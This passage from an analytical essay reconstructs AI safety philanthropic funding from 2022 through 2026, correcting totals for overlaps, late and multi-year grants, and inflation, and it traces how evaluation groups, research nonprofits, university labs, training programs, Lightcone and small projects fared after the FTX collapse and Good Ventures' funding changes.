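| **Philanthropy** | **$134 million** | **$88.3 million** | **About $99 million** |
| National Science Foundation | $5 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $3 million | $3 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | Not listed | $9.9 million | $9.9 million |
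| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Not listed | Not listed | Up to $11 million |
| UK taskforce | $20 million | Not listed | Counted separately |
| Companies' own safety teams | $30 million | Not listed | Left out |
| **Total** | **$189 million** | **$111.2 million** | **$120–131 million** |

### Overlaps, long grants and late entries

The corrections in the last column mostly remove double counting and add Tallinn's other giving. McAleese had already removed some overlaps, but others remained. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from donors listed elsewhere in the table, and Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation program. Correcting these overlaps subtracts less than $6 million, while Tallinn's gifts outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's ordinary round add about $14 million, so the corrected total for philanthropy is higher than McAleese's.

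Grants that run for several years are harder to correct for, because the databases often don't give their length. Spreading a grant evenly over its term doesn't always matter. For example, Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, when spread this way, adds the same amount to 2022 and 2024, so it barely affects the comparison between them.

If Open Philanthropy's average AI grant instead lasted two years, half of the $72 million from 2022 would move into 2023, and half of the $46 million from 2023 would move into 2024. Grantees would have had about $59 million from Open Philanthropy to spend in 2023 and $55 million in 2024. The worst year would then be 2024, because in 2023 grantees were still spending part of the large grants made before the collapse. Total philanthropic funding for 2024 would be about $91 million, with other funders' grants counted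 in the year they were made. The 2022 total, calculated the same way, would be higher as long as Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021 exceeded $16 million, of which the Berkeley center alone received $11 million.

Unpublished grants have the opposite effect. Some never appear in Open Philanthropy's database, and others appear months late. When the first version of *Historical EA funding data* came out in August 2022, the database seemed to include grants only up to about June. McAleese compiled his 2022 total the following year, after most late entries had appeared, but he counted 2024 within weeks of its end. His method therefore makes funding in the most recent year look lower than it was.

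The same problem affects later counts. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025, totaling about $400 million. A fuller version of its table, from Manifund (2026), lists 232 grants totaling $409 million.

The database's labels can also mislead people who download it. Open Philanthropy tagged some grants with both "Longtermism" and the narrower AI heading, but the downloaded file kept only one tag. One reader of the 2022 tally concluded from the file that Open Philanthropy had given AI just $1.8 million so far that year. The tally's author replied that a March grant of more than $13 million, apparently the one to MIT, was listed only under "Longtermism".

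Philanthropy in 2024 would have reached $119 million if Open Philanthropy's AI grants had been about $20 million larger than McAleese found. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied 15% of Open Philanthropy's money across all its causes. If they supplied the same share of its AI money, that would add $11 million. Late entries could add the other $9 million. A recovery in 2024 is therefore possible even on a narrow count, but the published grants don't show one.

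### What the $168 million does to the total

The choice of figure for Open Philanthropy affects the total more than all these corrections combined. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later reported raises his 2024 total from $111.2 million to about $216 million, or $211 million after removing the overlaps. That would be more than three-quarters above the 2022 total of $119 million.

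The comparison is not valid because the 2024 total would include unpublished grants and tens of millions of dollars for field-building, while the 2022 total would not. This difference in coverage could produce a large increase even if funding had not grown.

The 2022 total can only partly be calculated the same way. It comes to between $108 million and $181 million, made up of $32 million from the Future Fund, $15 million from other private donors, and $61 million to $134 million in published non-policy grants from Open Philanthropy. The matching total for 2024 is about $204 million, which combines the $168 million with roughly $36 million from other private donors.

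The broad count also appears higher for 2024 than for 2022, by 13% to 89%. But the 2022 range leaves out Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants and the $34 million that the Future Fund had committed to the effective altruism movement by June 2022. Some of that $34 million served the same purpose as Open Philanthropy's field-building. Adding all of it to the top of the range gives $215 million, more than the 2024 total. Even so, funding probably recovered in 2024, because many community-building grants had little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing its 2022 commitments under the headings it uses now.

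### Allowing for inflation

US consumer prices were on average about 7% higher in 2024 than in 2022, so matching the purchasing power of $119 million took about $128 million. The corrected total for 2024, including government and company grants, is $120 million to $131 million. Funding therefore recovered narrowly before adjusting for inflation, but it is unclear whether it recovered after the adjustment.

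Whether consumer prices are the right measure is debatable. When a reader of *Historical EA funding data* suggested adjusting for inflation, another objected that "this money isn't being spent on bread" and that funders would otherwise have invested it. The objector later conceded, because a grant pays for rent and salaries at the prices of the year it is spent. The side in favor of adjusting also suggested an index of wages for skilled office workers. AI safety organizations hire from the same pool as AI companies, which raised their pay offers quickly in these years, so an index of the safety organizations' actual costs would probably have risen by more than 7%.

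### The climate comparison

A 2025 appeal to other donors by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) implies a much larger total. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that philanthropy for limiting climate change came to about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million, at least twice the highest total above.

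The climate figure is sound enough, since it matches ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025), which estimates that foundations and individuals worldwide gave $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion to address climate change in 2023. The AI figure is harder to trace because the appeal doesn't list the grants behind its ratio.

Counting everything that might reasonably belong brings the total to about $325 million, which is $125 million below the bottom of the implied range. Climate philanthropy would be 29 to 49 times as large. Coefficient Giving's $168 million and the other private donors' $36 million account for $204 million of the total. Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could add up to $40 million. The rest is a generous $50 million for Open Philanthropy's policy grants and the roughly $30 million that Macroscopic Ventures gave to all its causes.

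Part of the gap may be rounding, because a single ratio cannot fit a range whose top is 1.7 times its bottom. Coefficient Giving may also have been estimating a broader total. Its phrase "safety and security" could cover work on cyberattacks and other misuse that McAleese would leave out. ClimateWorks includes individual donors, most of whose gifts never appear in a grant database, and a similar allowance for individuals would raise the AI total. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to have exaggerated for effect, since a larger figure for AI weakened the case that the field was short of money. Nobody has published a figure for 2022 on the same basis, so the $450 million to $750 million range cannot help date the recovery.

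According to the climate report, climate philanthropy rose by about 20% in 2023, and ClimateWorks estimates that giving to all causes rose by around 10%. AI safety philanthropy fell by about a third in the same year, so a general slump in giving cannot explain the fall.

### A wider count of grants

In November 2025 Jacco Rubens updated *Historical EA funding data* to cover grants from 2022 onward. He combined the databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, and converted all amounts into 2025 dollars. His tally covers all the causes that effective altruists support and includes AI in a larger category for long-term and existential risks.

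Rubens also changed how the tally handled double counting. The 2022 version had apparently dropped any GiveWell grant that listed Open Philanthropy among its donors. If Open Philanthropy had supplied $2 million of a $10 million grant, this would have removed the other $8 million as well. Rubens instead deleted the duplicates from the Open Philanthropy data and checked more of them by hand.

He first concluded that grantmaking had been on "a steady downward trend" since 2022. A reader suggested that only global health grants had declined and that funding for the other causes was stable or growing. Another reader checked the numbers and found that grants for the other causes had fallen more between 2022 and 2024, by 13% for long-term risks and 23% for animal welfare, compared with 9% for global health. The 13% drop is adjusted for inflation, and without that adjustment it was about 7%.

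Other readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database appeared to lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that the tally had no data for Longview or Founders Pledge. Rubens added both advisers and raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants. Overall funding no longer seemed to be declining, and he withdrew some of his original observations. But he warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were "really not comparable with earlier years". The $168 million cannot be compared with McAleese's 2022 total for the same reason.

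The 13% fall is weak evidence about AI funding, because the category also includes pandemics and other dangers. A reader asked whether money had moved from those causes to AI. Rubens looked only at Open Philanthropy's grants and found more for AI than over the previous five years or so, and about the same for the other long-term risks. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the shrinking budgets of several well-known groups that study other catastrophes. The breakdown left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, so it would not have shown any cuts they made.

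Rubens now refers people to the *EA Grants Database*, a website that opened in February 2026 and automatically collects funders' published grants. It will make such counts quicker and easier to check, but it cannot include grants that funders don't publish, so it won't resolve the uncertainty about 2024.

### Funding against need

Regaining the 2022 level would not have been enough if the field had more good work to pay for. Berger's estimate that fundable catastrophic-risk projects were growing by about 50% a year allows a rough test. If N is the amount those projects needed in 2022, the amount t years later is

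N × 1.5ᵗ.

If the amount of fundable work grew by 50% a year, $100 of it in 2022 would have become $150 in 2023, $225 in 2024, about $338 in 2025 and $506 in 2026. A field that received $100 in both 2022 and 2024 would have paid for all of this work in 2022 and 44% of it in 2024.

On the narrow count, philanthropy needed to reach $268 million in 2024 to keep pace with the growth in fundable work since 2022, but it reached $99 million. On the broad count, it needed between $243 million and $407 million and reached about $204 million. The broad total grew by 6% to 37% a year, depending on the assumption about 2022, and even the highest rate was too slow to keep pace.

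The test depends on the assumption that need grows 50% a year, which is one funder's rough estimate for AI and biosecurity together. Growth may already have been slowing when Berger made that estimate. If need grew 25% a year instead, $100 of need would become $156 by 2024, and funding at the top of the broad count's range would have kept pace. Growth in need also depends partly on funding. Berger attributed it to the growing number of people working on catastrophic risks, many of whom entered the field through courses and fellowships that Open Philanthropy paid for. Cutting those programs would eventually slow the growth in need and make the remaining money look more adequate, although the field would be worse off.

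Some independent evidence suggests that good work was still going unfunded. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically recommend to outside donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures was spending in the field. Part of that advantage had little to do with a shortage of money, because some policy groups were a poor fit for Good Ventures and others wanted most of their income from elsewhere. For each dollar a new donor gave to the latter groups, Good Ventures could give roughly another dollar.

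### When funding regained each level

The 2025 totals are large enough to settle most of the remaining cases. The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $554 million, and those of Manifund's version to $566 million. Both sums contain overlaps and some money for other causes. They also include Longview and Macroscopic, which the 2022 total leaves out.

A narrower estimate for 2025 is about $178 million. It assumes that a count like McAleese's would have captured 38% of Coefficient Giving's official $351 million, the same share as in 2024, which gives $133 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds about $29 million, including matching pledges, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the fund's $34 million in recommendations that year went to AI. Schmidt Sciences contributed $10 million and Manifund $6 million.

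The 38% is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Consumer prices were about 10% higher in 2025 than in 2022, so matching 2022's $119 million took roughly $131 million. Philanthropy would have reached that even if only 25% of Coefficient Giving's money had qualified. The broad count for 2025 is about $396 million, well above the 2022 total even if the old database missed a third of Open Philanthropy's grants that year.

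The highest estimate of what people in 2022 expected is about $240 million a year, or $264 million in 2025 dollars. The narrow count did not reach that in 2025 but should pass it easily in 2026. Besides Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion, the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that has a large stake in OpenAI and made no AI safety grants in 2025. Some of that money will pay for work outside McAleese's definition, such as studying how AI affects young people. Manifund's table adds $100 million from the Astralis Foundation but lowers the estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million. The two versions total $1.78 billion and $1.85 billion for the year.

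To pass the need-adjusted test, funding on the broad count would have to reach between $547 million and $916 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be enough by itself, though with little to spare if several of its largest grants cover later years. The table gives 2022 levels in 2024 dollars, except in the last row, which applies the 50% growth instead of an inflation adjustment.

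| 2022 baseline | Whose money counts | Level to reach in 2024 | Total for 2024 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | Philanthropy, published AI grants | $107–128 million | $99 million | 2025 |
| Money committed | Philanthropy, published AI grants | $128 million | $99 million | 2025 |
| Money committed, with estimated promises after July | Philanthropy, published AI grants | $155 million | $99 million | 2025 |
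| The Future Fund's plan for 2022 | Philanthropy, published AI grants | $145 million | $99 million | 2025 |
| What others expected it to give later | Philanthropy, published AI grants | $139–257 million | $99 million | 2025 for the low end, 2026 for the high end |
| Money committed | Philanthropy, with field-building and unpublished grants | $116–194 million, possibly more | $204 million | Probably 2024, otherwise 2025 |
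| Money committed | Published AI grants plus government and company grants | $128 million | $120–131 million | 2024 or 2025 |
| Money committed | The same plus the British institute's budget | $128 million | $185–215 million | 2024, or 2023 if the full £100 million counts when announced |
| What others expected the Future Fund to give later | The same plus the British institute's budget | $139–257 million | $185–215 million | 2024 for the low end, 2025 for the high end |
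| Money committed, growing 50% a year with fundable work | Philanthropy, with field-building and unpublished grants | $243–407 million | $204 million | Probably 2026 |

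## Which kinds of organizations recovered

Groups that test AI models had much more money in 2024 than in 2022, and university labs probably had more too. Small projects had much less, and so did several groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. The FTX collapse explains only part of these differences, because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures also changed what they would pay for.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the field's yearly totals by type of recipient, but one can be made from Open Philanthropy's database for the $72 million of AI grants it made in 2022. The last column of the table shows where each type of recipient stood two years later, counting money from all funders.

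| Kind of recipient | Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022 | Had funding recovered by the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that test AI models | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Other research nonprofits | $20.9 million | Some had |
| University labs and doctoral students | $17.5 million, including $13.3 million for MIT | Probably |
| Policy institutes | $11.1 million | Probably, but not all of them |
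| Training programs | $5.6 million | The larger ones probably had |
| Individuals | $0.7 million | No |

The table leaves out the $14.5 million for deep learning projects, which has no recipient listed in the database, and about $0.5 million of miscellaneous grants. It also shows little of the funding that individuals and small projects received in 2022, because most of it came from the Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

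### Groups that test AI models

METR, a California nonprofit, tests whether AI models can do dangerous things without human help. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. In 2022, the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised about $5 million for all the center's work. In 2024, METR alone took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

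Some of the $13.6 million may have been raised in earlier years. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equaled its surplus for the year, so it seems to have started the year with no net assets of its own. The Alignment Research Center may have transferred the team's reserves when the two separated. Even so, METR spent well over the total in 2024 that those three funders had promised the Alignment Research Center in 2022.

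Open Philanthropy contributed little to this growth. Benjamin Todd, who assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, wrote in December of that year that METR had not received Open Philanthropy money recently. He also described Apollo Research, a newer group, as the leading testing organization in Europe, with a budget in the millions.

### The October 2024 analysis

Open Philanthropy spent about $19 million on evaluations and benchmarks, or 68% of the $28 million covered by the October 2024 analysis, mostly through one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Its funding for everything else in the analysis had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

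The analyst distinguished "direct" work, such as finding ways to control AI systems, from "investment", such as training people or measuring what models can do. He concluded that very few grants directly supported making AI systems safe. He worried that tests would reveal how and when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with much of the analysis but defended the tests. He argued that people will be more willing to pay for safeguards if the tests show that models are becoming more dangerous. There is some evidence that developers and governments use the tests. Coefficient Giving points to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems developed at Stanford with its support, which testers now often use before a new model's release. But the analyst doubted that a bad result would delay a release, and Cybench's use doesn't establish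 that it would.

The 80% figure is too high, though some obvious objections to it make little difference. Excluding MATS and the MIT study lowers the 2022 total from $62.1 million to about $44 million, and the $10.8 million projected for 2024 is still 75% below that. Also excluding the $14.5 million for deep learning projects would reduce the fall to 63%, but the analyst wanted more of exactly that kind of research.

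He also sorted most grants by their titles, and many titles don't show what the money is for. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center in November 2022 was titled "general support", although the center was building its testing team at the time. Sorting by title would put the whole grant under other research, which makes the later shift toward testing look larger.

The grants missing from the $28 million total affect the estimated cut most. The grantmaker called that total a modest underestimate, but Berger's figure for the full year was about $50 million. If testing still received $19 million, other research received $31 million, 3% to 18% less than the $32 million to $38 million it received in 2022. If testing kept its 68% share, other research received $16 million, 50% to 58% less than in 2022. So Open Philanthropy probably cut its support for research other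 than testing, but by much less than 80%.

### Other research nonprofits

Redwood Research's revenue was $12.0 million in 2022, $10.0 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Its spending fell from $12.8 million in 2022 to $2.9 million in 2024.

The FTX collapse doesn't seem to have caused this. In 2022 Redwood also employed the head of operations at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. In 2023 he and two other managers got part of their pay from a related organization, so Redwood had probably spun off the office. Four Redwood researchers also left in the second half of 2023 or shortly before. Redwood's filings for 2022 and 2023 therefore cover a larger organization that did different work.

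US nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant when the donor promises it, so revenue of $22,060 does not mean that funders had turned Redwood down. Redwood ended 2023 with $8.3 million in net assets, nearly three years of spending at its 2024 rate. It was also in close touch with its main funder, Open Philanthropy, whose Ajeya Cotra sat on its board until August 2024. Its 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving comes to about $35 million a year, almost three times what it spent in 2022.

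The Center for AI Safety's finances are harder to interpret. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists the center's 2022 revenue as $6.66 million and its spending as about $0.8 million. Good Ventures supplied $5.16 million of that revenue, leaving $1.5 million from everyone else, so the total cannot include all of the $6.5 million that FTX's estate wanted back. The center may have treated the FTX money as a debt it might have to repay, or another organization may have received it on the center's behalf.

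Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million from nine grantmakers for 2023 and 2024 together, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures. The $9.2 million probably includes the same $5.16 million grant, because subtracting it leaves $4.03 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave the center in April 2023. Adding the two sources together would count the larger grant twice and overstate the growth.

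That list shows no 2024 grants from Good Ventures to the center, and Todd wrote that the center was not receiving money from Open Philanthropy. He put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants to the center and its political arm at $2.7 million. In addition to any losses from FTX, the center lost its largest donor about a year after the collapse. Neither side seems to have published the reasons.

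FAR AI, which opened in 2022, grew throughout this period. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.2 million in 2022, and Tallinn's funds promised it about $4 million in 2023. In 2025 it secured over $30 million in commitments, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its backers included Schmidt Sciences and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, neither of which gave AI safety grants in 2022. In 2024, Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving groups like FAR AI too little, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers.

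### University labs

University labs could apply for most of the new government and company money. The National Science Foundation program and OpenAI's fast grants account for about $20 million of the 2024 total in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, though labs had to share that money with nonprofits and independent researchers. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's AI grants to universities in 2022, excluding the MIT study, came to only $4.2 million. They paid for doctoral fellowships and for research at Berkeley, Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and a few other universities.

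The comparison is less favorable if the $14.5 million for deep learning projects also went mainly to universities. Academic labs would then have received about $19 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 excluding MIT, or $32 million including it. They could still have matched the $32 million in 2024, but only by also winning a good share of the $19 million for tests.

Academic funding kept growing. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, made 27 grants in 2025, averaging about $370,000 each. Little of this money helped the academics whom FTX had let down. Kettnaker, for example, was in Britain and could not have applied to the National Science Foundation program.

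### Training programs

The larger training programs kept their main funder, Open Philanthropy. It supported MATS in 2022 and 2024 and gave $2.0 million in 2022 to BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025.

AI Safety Camp had no such backer. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX money, and after the collapse its organizers froze $255,000 in case the estate claimed it, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. That was about a year's pay for three people. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the ninth camp, with about 150 participants, as volunteers.

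*This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) says the organizers could not afford to run the camp again. They had raised €5,000 from a former participant and $7,000 from five other donors through Manifund, but they would have to return the $7,000 unless they raised another $21,000. The cheapest version of the camp cost $58,000, and a normal one cost $313,000 for about 160 people, or roughly $2,000 each.

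The camp's usual funders did not replace the lost money, for various reasons. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy turned down a brief request to replace the frozen funds, and its regular programs did not fit a camp that had no university backing and was not very selective. One organizer had also criticized Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and thought the criticism had not helped. The same person assessed the camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and was not very interested in most of its projects. Another grantmaker thought the quality of project leaders had fallen markedly since 2021.

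Former participants disagreed, with some evidence. Six of them worked at Apollo Research, including both of its co-founders, and one said he would probably never have entered the field without the camp. It is hard to know how many of them would have entered it anyway.

AI Safety Camp survived on a minimal budget. In January 2025, Remmelt was still asking for money for the eleventh edition in *We don't want to post again*. Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $90,000, plus up to $110,000 if other donors matched it, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. The full $200,000 would cover less than two-thirds of the cost of a normal camp.

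### Policy institutes and the areas Good Ventures left

Policy institutes as a group probably had more money in 2024 than in 2022. Subtracting the two estimates of Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants ($34 million and $50 million) from McAleese's $63.6 million leaves $14 million to $30 million, compared with $11 million for policy in 2022. This evidence is weak because the three figures come from different lists of grants. The group total also hides large differences between institutes.

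In December 2024, Todd argued that the AI safety community had grown quickly since ChatGPT and that funding had not kept pace. The published totals support him, since philanthropic grants were lower in 2024 than in 2022. But he was more concerned about who could get the money, because Good Ventures supplied more than half of it and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work.

Good Ventures had stopped funding Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. It had also stopped funding the "rationality community", a network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom had worried about AI for years. Todd's examples from this community included MIRI and Lightcone. Good Ventures had also given up outreach to high school students and work on questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether they could be sentient.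 Many of the more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem under the influence of an American funder.

Todd guessed that the affected groups had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The 2024 totals fit this fairly well. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave 36% of the money by the narrow count of published grants and 18% by the broad count. He also estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than the one faced by groups Good Ventures could fund.

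Todd had seen that round's applications, but he was also urging people to donate. At least one reader sold $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate the money.

The narrow totals leave out several of these losses. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $6.2 million to Lightcone, SPARC (a summer program for talented teenagers) and Non-trivial, another program for high school students. It filed all three grants under community growth, so they were never part of the $72 million for AI, and the end of this funding did not reduce the AI total.

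Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, answered similar complaints around the same time. He wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them over the previous year to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some conservative policy advocacy, though the limits were fuzzy.

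Berger estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 85% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, across all causes. This supports Muehlhauser, who rejected a critic's guess that the share was still about 95%. But the critic wanted to exclude grants that other donors would have made anyway, and nobody has published a figure that excludes them.

The tens of millions Muehlhauser reported are also consistent with the higher funding bar Todd described. Muehlhauser did not say how much had gone to the groups Good Ventures had stopped funding, and he acknowledged that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A group that had relied on one large funder now had to persuade several smaller ones.

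Muehlhauser and the critic disagreed more deeply about conservative groups. Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative work on AI policy, and that his team had spent years looking for good proposals and found few. The critic replied that people are less likely to start such groups when they know the field's largest funder is closed to them. If so, Good Ventures' own policy partly caused the shortage of proposals. Either explanation could be right, and a count of grants cannot distinguish between them.

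Some of these gaps remained a year later. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving again gave conservative policy groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures. It also said that groups working on European policy benefit from having European donors. More money from Good Ventures would not meet that need.

### Lightcone's two losses

Lightcone Infrastructure lost both FTX and Good Ventures as donors. The Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been its three main sources of money. It cut its spending from about $8 million a year in 2022 to about $3 million a year by the end of 2023.

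FTX's estate sued Lightcone, which had already spent or contractually committed its Future Fund grants by the time of the bankruptcy. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers, according to its late-2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. So at least one AI safety organization faced the clawbacks that other grantees feared.

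Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million toward the settlement, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would pay only half of any grant the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until Lightcone had made up $1.29 million of that money.

Open Philanthropy withdrew its support for Lightcone in stages. It had given Lightcone $4.5 million in September 2022. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a further $2.96 million over two years, or about $1.5 million a year. This included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except the online forum LessWrong and some new projects. After that, Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Lightcone's appeal, most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding, and the obstacle was possible harm to Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone had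 lost its grant and so had a stake in this account, but Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy often declined good work for reasons other than quality.

By the appeal's very rough estimate, which assumes the three funders gave equal amounts, Lightcone kept one-sixth of its 2022 funding. Losing the Future Fund removed a third, losing Good Ventures removed another third, and the repayments to Tallinn halved the last third. FTX therefore accounted for the loss of half the original funding, counting the settlement, and Good Ventures for the loss of a third.

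Individuals made up some of the difference, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023. Lightcone also owns a conference center in Berkeley, which earned about $1.8 million in 2024 but cost $2.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Lightcone had $200,000 in the bank when it asked for $3 million to get through the next year. It raised about that much and stayed open, but it was still asking the public for donations a year later.

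### Small and new projects

Small projects lost more than any other group when FTX failed. By June 2022, the Future Fund's regrantors and open call had promised $16 million to AI projects, many of them new or run by one person. The Long-Term Future Fund added about $7 million that year, if two-thirds of its grants were for AI, as in 2023. In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund together gave AI projects $5.5 million, about a quarter of the $23 million promised in 2022. If FTX paid about half of what it promised, small projects still received little more than a third as much in 2024 as in 2022.

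Lightspeed's single funding round had helped in 2023, and students could apply to OpenAI for funding at the start of 2024, but small projects could not turn to either the following year. Larger funders could not easily fill the gap. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was likely to miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000 and anyone who needed a quick answer.

New money for this group arrived in 2026. Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's grant program, expects to give $20 million that year and plans four application rounds annually, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. BlueDot, which had previously only received grants, started making them and plans to give about $4 million to individuals and new projects. With the $6 million expected from Manifund, the total would be $30 million. That is more than small projects were promised in 2022, though some of it may go to established organizations.

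Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, through which Lightcone passes money on to others. Good Ventures, which Moskovitz co-founded, had stopped funding Lightcone two years before he donated.
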